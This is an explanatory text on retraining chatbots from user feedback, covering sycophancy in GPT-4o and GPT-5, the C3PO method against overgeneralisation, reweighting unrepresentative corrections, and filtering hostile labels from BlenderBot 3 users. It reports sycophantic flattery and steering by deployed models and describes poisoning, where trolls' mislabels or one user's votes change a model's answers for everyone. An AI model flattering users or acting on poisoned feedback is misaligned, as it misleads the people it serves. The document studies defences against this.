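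OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) describes a more direct remedy, in which the company scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On an offline test where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and the version that reasons before answering 0.040. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

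In the business-plan example, suppose the flattering reply has a sycophancy score of 0.7 and the critical one 0.1. Subtracting 0.2 times these scores from the totals at w = 0.4 gives 0.58 and 0.62, so the critical reply again scores higher. The penalty works only for sycophancy that the scoring model detects, and the booking chatbot's filter missed its subtler steering. If OpenAI used similar scoring in training and testing, the improvement may look larger than it is.

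OpenAI later worked with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. It reported in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that an October update had cut unsatisfactory replies in such conversations by 65–80%.

Some users found GPT-5 cold, and OpenAI was soon under pressure to please them again. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that in December Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", including one-click feedback. He reportedly believed that OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects and could now benefit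 from the increase in use. Anthropic, by contrast, rules out training on Claude Code's session ratings.

The article about Altman's memo also complicates OpenAI's explanation of the April update. In passages quoted by the blogger ziyunli, people involved in the training say GPT-4o had already learned from users' choices between pairs of replies, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. That could help explain why the March version was also sycophantic. Early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on these choices were popular with users but improved little on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning.

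## C3PO and BlenderBot 3: narrow, unrepresentative and hostile corrections

OpenAI had ratings from millions of people when it updated GPT-4o. A travel company with a new support system may have only a few dozen corrections, so each one influences the retrained model far more. A correction may be right for only one fare, or it may come from a customer with unusual tastes or from someone trying to break the system.

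### Corrections that spread too far

If the company trains the system on the worker's sentence, "You can move this booking to Sunday at no charge," the system should learn to offer free changes on fares that allow them. It could instead learn to offer them on every fare, or to add "at no charge" to answers about luggage. The worker had no reason to mention the fare, so the sentence doesn't rule out these mistakes. Researchers call it *overgeneralisation* when a model applies feedback in contexts where it doesn't belong.

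Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) studied the problem in *RLVF*, using written instructions such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." Someone who asks for this may still want emojis in messages to friends. Their method, Contextualized Critiques with Constrained Preference Optimization (C3PO), turns one such instruction into a training set.

1. GPT-4 lists categories of request in which the feedback might matter, and writes *in-scope* prompts, to which it applies.
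2. In the same categories, GPT-4 writes *near-scope* prompts. These look similar, but the feedback should not change the replies.
3. The software adds *out-of-scope* prompts from a public dataset, which have nothing to do with the feedback.
4. The model in training answers every prompt. For the in-scope prompts, it then revises its answer to follow the feedback.

One instruction in the study asked for code without explanations in reply to specific Python questions.

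| Prompt | Example | Goal of training |
|---|---|---|
| In-scope | "Write a basic Queue class in Python." | Reply with code only |
| Near-scope | "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?" | Reply as before |
| Out-of-scope | "When did the Haitian revolution begin?" | Reply as before |

Each in-scope prompt gives a preference pair, with the revised answer as the chosen reply and the original as the rejected one. The loss has three parts:

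loss = DPO loss on the in-scope pairs + λ₁ · supervised loss on the out-of-scope replies + λ₂ · supervised loss on the near-scope replies

The supervised terms use the model's own earlier replies as targets, so the loss rises if training makes those replies less likely. Airbnb's old labels probably had a similar effect when the company mixed them with new ones. For the booking system, a near-scope prompt would be the same request to move to Sunday, but on a fare that forbids changes, with the old refusal as its target. This works only where the old reply was right, because if the old system also gave wrong answers about luggage, C3PO would preserve them.

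Stephan and colleagues also worked out what DPO aims for when one model writes both sides of the pair:

target probability ∝ (probability when revising)^(1/β) · (original probability)^(1 − 1/β)

With β = 1, the target is the model's behaviour when it revises with the feedback in its prompt. A smaller β moves the target further from the model's normal behaviour. For example, if the model gives a code-only answer 20% of the time normally and 80% of the time when revising, β = 0.5 sets the target at about 98%. This is a bigger change than the feedback itself produced, so small values of β may make overgeneralisation worse.

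### Did C3PO contain the feedback?

The researchers wrote 50 pieces of feedback and had GPT-4 write another 50. For each one, they trained Mistral-7B and compared its new replies with its old ones. They used simple rules, such as measuring length, to score the replies for 14 pieces of feedback and GPT-4 for the rest.

For in-scope prompts, a score of 1 means the new reply follows the feedback much better than the old one, and −1 means the reverse. For the other prompts, the researchers averaged the absolute value of the change, so 0 is best. The overall score is the mean of the in-scope score and one minus the average for the other prompts.

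| Method | Improvement where the feedback applies | Change where it doesn't | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt, no training | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| The same, but the model first reasons about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on revised replies | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| The same, plus old replies to other prompts | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| DPO on the in-scope pairs only | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
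| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.71 |

A model that ignored the feedback would score 0.50 overall, so DPO without the extra terms did worse than no training. C3PO followed the feedback somewhat less than a model with the instruction in its prompt, but its behavior changed far less where the feedback did not apply.

The figure for DPO may exaggerate overgeneralisation. Outside the feedback's scope, a change in either direction raises the score, even if the replies only became randomly worse or just different. Within scope, such changes partly cancel out. The scores of 0.52 and 0.33 therefore can't show that DPO applied the feedback more often in the wrong places than in the right ones.

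The test was also easier than real use because GPT-4 wrote both the training and test prompts for the same categories, so C3PO trained the model on boundary cases like those in the test. Customers will ask about fares and combinations of rules that GPT-4's prompts didn't cover.

A stricter constraint made the model follow the feedback much less where it applied. In this variant, the model had to match its old probabilities for every possible token on prompts outside the feedback's scope, rather than just learn to reproduce its old replies. Some freedom to change on those prompts seems necessary for the model to learn anything.

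C3PO handles one correction at a time, but a company will have many. Stephan and colleagues trained a separate small set of add-on weights for each piece of feedback, then added two sets together. In ten such pairs, the combined model followed both instructions about as well as the separate models had. This is encouraging for combining two preferences, but it is little evidence that the method would work for a support desk with three hundred rules, some of which will conflict.

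### Scope in later work

Newer models are probably better than Mistral-7B at judging when an instruction in the prompt applies, but training on feedback still raises the same problem. Liu and colleagues found in 2025 that learning from the content of users' feedback helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones, possibly because one user's wishes don't carry over to another's detailed request. Don-Yehiya and colleagues responded by filtering out complaints that shouldn't apply to everyone, and RLHI put a description of the user in the context.

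*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of training on written feedback, describes another choice relevant to the problem, which is whether to keep the criticism in the context when training a model on revised replies. Early methods left it out, as RLHI does, but later ones have kept it in so that the model learns how a given criticism should change a reply.

Keeping the criticism in the context should limit overgeneralisation, because the model learns to make the change when somebody asks for it. But the next customer may have to ask as well. For the booking correction, the fare rule is probably the best thing to add to the context, because it also applies to customers who never complain and identifies those whose bookings can't be moved.

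### Corrections from unusual users

A correction can have the right scope for the person who wrote it and still not reflect what most other users want. Suppose 900 of a chatbot's 1,000 users want short replies and 100 want long ones, but those who want long replies are much more likely to send corrections.

| | Want short replies | Want long replies |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 900 | 100 |
| Share who send a correction | 1% | 20% |
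| Corrections received | 9 | 20 |
| Weight per correction | 1 / 0.01 = 100 | 1 / 0.20 = 5 |
| Weighted total | 900 | 100 |

The company receives 29 corrections, and 20 of them ask for longer replies. If it trains on them unweighted, it will lengthen replies even though 90% of its users oppose this. It can fix the imbalance by weighting each correction by the inverse of its sender's response rate, as Zhao and colleagues proposed for Airbnb's support workers. Each of the other nine corrections then represents 100 users and each of the 20 represents five, which restores the true ratio of 90 users against longer replies to 10 for them.

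In training, the software multiplies the loss on each record by its weight. Suppose a reward model only has to learn the difference in reward between a long reply and a short one. Under Bradley–Terry, a model trained on the raw corrections scores the long reply higher by log(20/9) = 0.80, while one trained on the weighted corrections scores the short reply higher by log(900/100) = 2.20.

However, a chatbot trained on that reward will give nearly everyone short replies, rather than giving long ones to a tenth of its users, because a short reply scores higher for any user it knows nothing about. To give long replies to the 100 users who prefer them, it needs something in the context that identifies them.

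### When weighting fails

The table assumes that the company knows what each user prefers. In practice it sees 29 corrections and has to infer the preferences of the 971 silent users. It has to estimate response rates from things it can observe, such as age, country or how often people use the product. If none of these is related to the preference for length, every correction gets the same weight, and 20 of the 29 are still for longer replies.

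Whether users send corrections also depends on how the chatbot currently behaves. The 900 may send few corrections because they are satisfied with its short replies. If the company lengthens the replies, they may start complaining and the other group may stop. Weights estimated before an update can therefore be wrong after it, so the company has to estimate them again for each round.

Large weights also make the result depend on very few people. A common formula for the effective size of a weighted sample is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here that is 1,000² / 90,500, or about 11, so the 29 weighted corrections are about as informative as 11 from a random sample. Weighting also can't recover the views of a group that sends no corrections.

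*CausalRM*, a 2026 method, applies the same idea to reward models. It estimates the probability that a user will give feedback on a particular reply, weights that feedback by the inverse, and separately adjusts for mistaken labels. Because the probability can vary from reply to reply, the method might handle users who speak up only when they are annoyed. Its reported gains are 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench, but both are safety benchmarks, so the gains don't show that the method has recovered what silent users want.

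Weighting also can't recover a preference that no available reply satisfied. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model writes only secular replies, users' choices between them may never reveal that some wanted a religious one.

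Their survey suggests that this happens often. They showed 15,000 people in five countries replies chosen to express different values, and found wide disagreement within every country. They asked 21 language models the same questions. The values in the models' English replies matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four replies to the same prompt, on average only 15% of the sets included a reply that leaned towards traditional values.

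Prompting a model to write four replies at once that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. Models also learned a wider range of preferences from data built this way than from data in which 21 different models answered independently. A company that shows users two versions of a reply should therefore check that the versions differ in ways users care about before it works on weights.

### Who gives feedback, and how much it matters

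Evidence on who gives feedback in real products is thin. In their 2023 survey, Cooper and Zafiroglu found that daily users of ChatGPT were more likely to press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and that people who had used AI tools before were more likely to write comments. Both relationships were weak. The respondents were also unrepresentative, since over three-quarters were aged 18 to 34 and 63% were men. Those who had never given feedback most often said they hadn't known they could.

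The people who respond can also change over time. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026) studied conversations in which Anthropic's assistant Claude might distort a user's beliefs or take over their personal decisions. Such conversations appeared to become more common in rated chats between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether Claude's behaviour had changed or different people had started rating it. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so weighting ratings to match the whole user base wouldn't necessarily discourage such behaviour.

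Differences in response rates do harm mainly when people want different things, which they often do. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in Britain and the United States talk with two anonymous models at once and choose between them. Across 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. One Mistral model came second among British users aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those aged 55 and over.

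Some of these shifts are probably noise, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate. But noise should affect political and ethnic groups as well, so the larger figure for age is likely real. If younger users send most of a product's feedback, retraining on it could move the product away from what older users prefer.

Petrova and colleagues could reweight their results to match census data because they had recruited people from every group and knew which group each person belonged to. A chatbot company may not know its users' ages, and collecting such details to weight their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings raises privacy problems.

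### Corrections from hostile users

When Meta put BlenderBot 3 on a public website, many people tried to provoke it. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* analyses 227,637 of the conversations and classes about a quarter as adversarial, meaning that a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of their messages. To check how reliable users' feedback was, the researchers took a sample of the bot's replies and had three crowdworkers judge each one.

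| What the user did | Replies judged good, ordinary conversations | Replies judged good, adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Gave no feedback | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Pressed thumbs-up | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| Marked it off topic | 38.8% | 35.6% |
| Marked it nonsensical | 54.4% | 48.2% |
| Marked it inappropriate | 44.0% | 50.0% |

Crowdworkers judged only about half of the thumbs-down replies to be bad, when the results are weighted by how common each reason for complaint was. That is still roughly three times the rate for replies without feedback, so a thumbs-down is informative.

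Hostile users' complaints were about as accurate as other people's, but their own messages were worse. Crowdworkers judged 75% of users' messages good in ordinary conversations and 47% in adversarial ones. Trolls were therefore probably a greater danger to a bot that imitates its users, as the self-feeding chatbot did, than to one that learns from their complaints. But the split depends on offensive language, so someone who voted dishonestly while staying polite would be counted as an ordinary user.

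The retrained bot, BlenderBot 3x, gave good replies 94.4% of the time, up from 85.3%. Its reward model was trained on the crowdworkers' judgements as well as users' flags, so some of the improvement is due to paid checking.

### Judging a label or the person who gave it

In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared ways of filtering out bad labels automatically. They simulated users who each labelled about ten messages as safe or unsafe. Half the users were honest and half were trolls of some kind. They then trained a small classifier on 200 of these labels.

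To check a label, the software trains the classifier on other parts of the data and asks whether its prediction agrees. The researchers used this check in several ways:

- **Single examples.** Drop every label that disagrees with the prediction.
- **Whole users.** Drop everything from a user whose labels disagree too often.
- **Both.** Drop the worst users, then drop the suspicious labels of those who remain.
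- **Blended score.** Judge each label partly by the user's other labels.

The blended score is

score = α · trust in this label + (1 − α) · average trust in the user's other labels

where trust is the probability that the classifier gives to the label the user chose. Suppose α is 0.5 and someone marks a borderline message safe, with a trust of 0.6. If their other labels average 0.9, the score is 0.75. If the others average 0.2, it is 0.40. With a threshold of 0.5, the software keeps the label from the reliable user and drops the same label from the unreliable one.

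The table gives the trained classifier's error rate on clean data, where guessing would score 50%.

| Filter | No trolls | Trolls who reverse 80% of labels | Trolls who mark everything safe | Trolls who send only subtle abuse, marked safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% | 21% |
| Single examples | 5% | 19% | 20% | 31% |
| Whole users | 6% | 23% | 20% | 38% |
| Both | 5% | 12% | 10% | 28% |
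| Blended score | 4% | 15% | 17% | 30% |
| Perfect knowledge of the bad labels | 4% | 8% | 6% | 5% |

Checking a user's whole record helped most when the software also checked each of their labels. Removing users based on their record alone often did worse than filtering single examples, partly because even a troll who reverses 80% of labels gets the other 20% right. With only 200 labels, discarding correct ones is harmful. Even with the best filter, only 54% of the examples removed in the second column were ones it was meant to catch.

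Every filter made the results in the last column worse. These trolls sent abuse without obvious swear words and always labelled it safe. Nobody else in the data labelled similar messages correctly, so the classifier had no examples to show that the trolls' labels were wrong. A company can't fix this by comparing users with one another, and needs some trusted labels for difficult cases.

Ju and colleagues also tested the idea on 527 real messages from BlenderBot 3's users, and again found that considering a person's other messages helped software find poor ones. This test did not measure how well such filters find dishonest votes. A person who has voted only once has no record to examine, and a banned troll can open a new account.

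### Mistaking a minority for trolls

Most people usually agree on whether a message is abusive, but not on whether a reply is too long, so a filter that looks for disagreement can remove honest people with uncommon tastes. In the example with 1,000 users, a classifier trained on the 29 unweighted corrections would learn that people want long replies, and might then treat the nine users who asked for short ones as trolls, even though those nine represent 90% of the users.

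Applying the weights first creates another risk, because each of those nine corrections counts 100 times. One prankster in that group would have as much influence as all 20 people who asked for longer replies. The company could cap the weights at 30, which would make the weighted totals 270 and 100. This would understate the majority's share, at 73%, but limit any one person's influence.

Large amounts of honest feedback don't remove the danger either. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found in experiments with small models that one ordinary user's votes could lastingly change a retrained model's answers to all users, including on matters of fact, without noticeably lowering its score on a general knowledge test.

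Undoing the effect of bad corrections after training may be difficult. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) simulated robots that learn from several people. When people only nudged the robot, deleting one user's corrections and retraining on the rest did not remove that user's influence, because the other users' corrections still contained some of it.

### Tests before release

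A developer can check for overgeneralisation by writing prompts just outside the scope of each important correction. The travel company could ask the system to move 200 bookings to Sunday, all on fares that forbid changes. If the old version wrongly offers a free change twice and the new one does so 30 times, the correction has overgeneralised. The fare table gives the right answers, so no model has to judge the replies. Where there is no such table, asking the old version every question twice shows how much its replies vary by chance.

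To find out what silent users want, the company has to ask some of them. It could pay a random sample of 200 users to compare the old and new versions without knowing which is which. In the example above, longer replies would please 69% of the people who sent corrections but only about 10% of this sample, with a margin of error of roughly four points. Even a survey this small would have prevented the mistake. The company would need a larger sample to get results for separate groups, since 200 random users would include only about 20 who want long replies.

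The developer should also keep all of each person's records in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, a model can score well by learning the tastes of a few frequent correctors. The developer could also retrain the model with the estimated response rate halved and then doubled for one group at a time. This would show whether the choice of version depends on a guess about who doesn't respond. Outside judges are useful too, because a reward model can share the bias of its training data, as the one that favoured Meta's version 12 probably did.

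Filters for dishonest feedback need their own test. Staff can add known false labels to a copy of the data, including some that are consistently wrong about difficult cases, and count how many the filter catches. They should also add honest feedback from people with unusual preferences and count how much of it the filter discards. A filter that removes most trolls' feedback but also discards honest feedback from older customers may do more harm than leaving the trolls' feedback in.

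General benchmarks will probably miss a false fact that came from one account, just as they missed a chatbot that misled only 2% of its users. A developer can check more directly by dividing 10,000 accounts into ten groups and retraining ten times, leaving out a different group each time. If an answer changes when one group is missing, the developer can keep dividing that group in half, and about ten more runs will isolate a single account. Each run has to start from a version that was not trained on the suspect feedback. Even then, the test may miss an account that influenced an earlier release, because other users' later corrections were responses to that release's answers.
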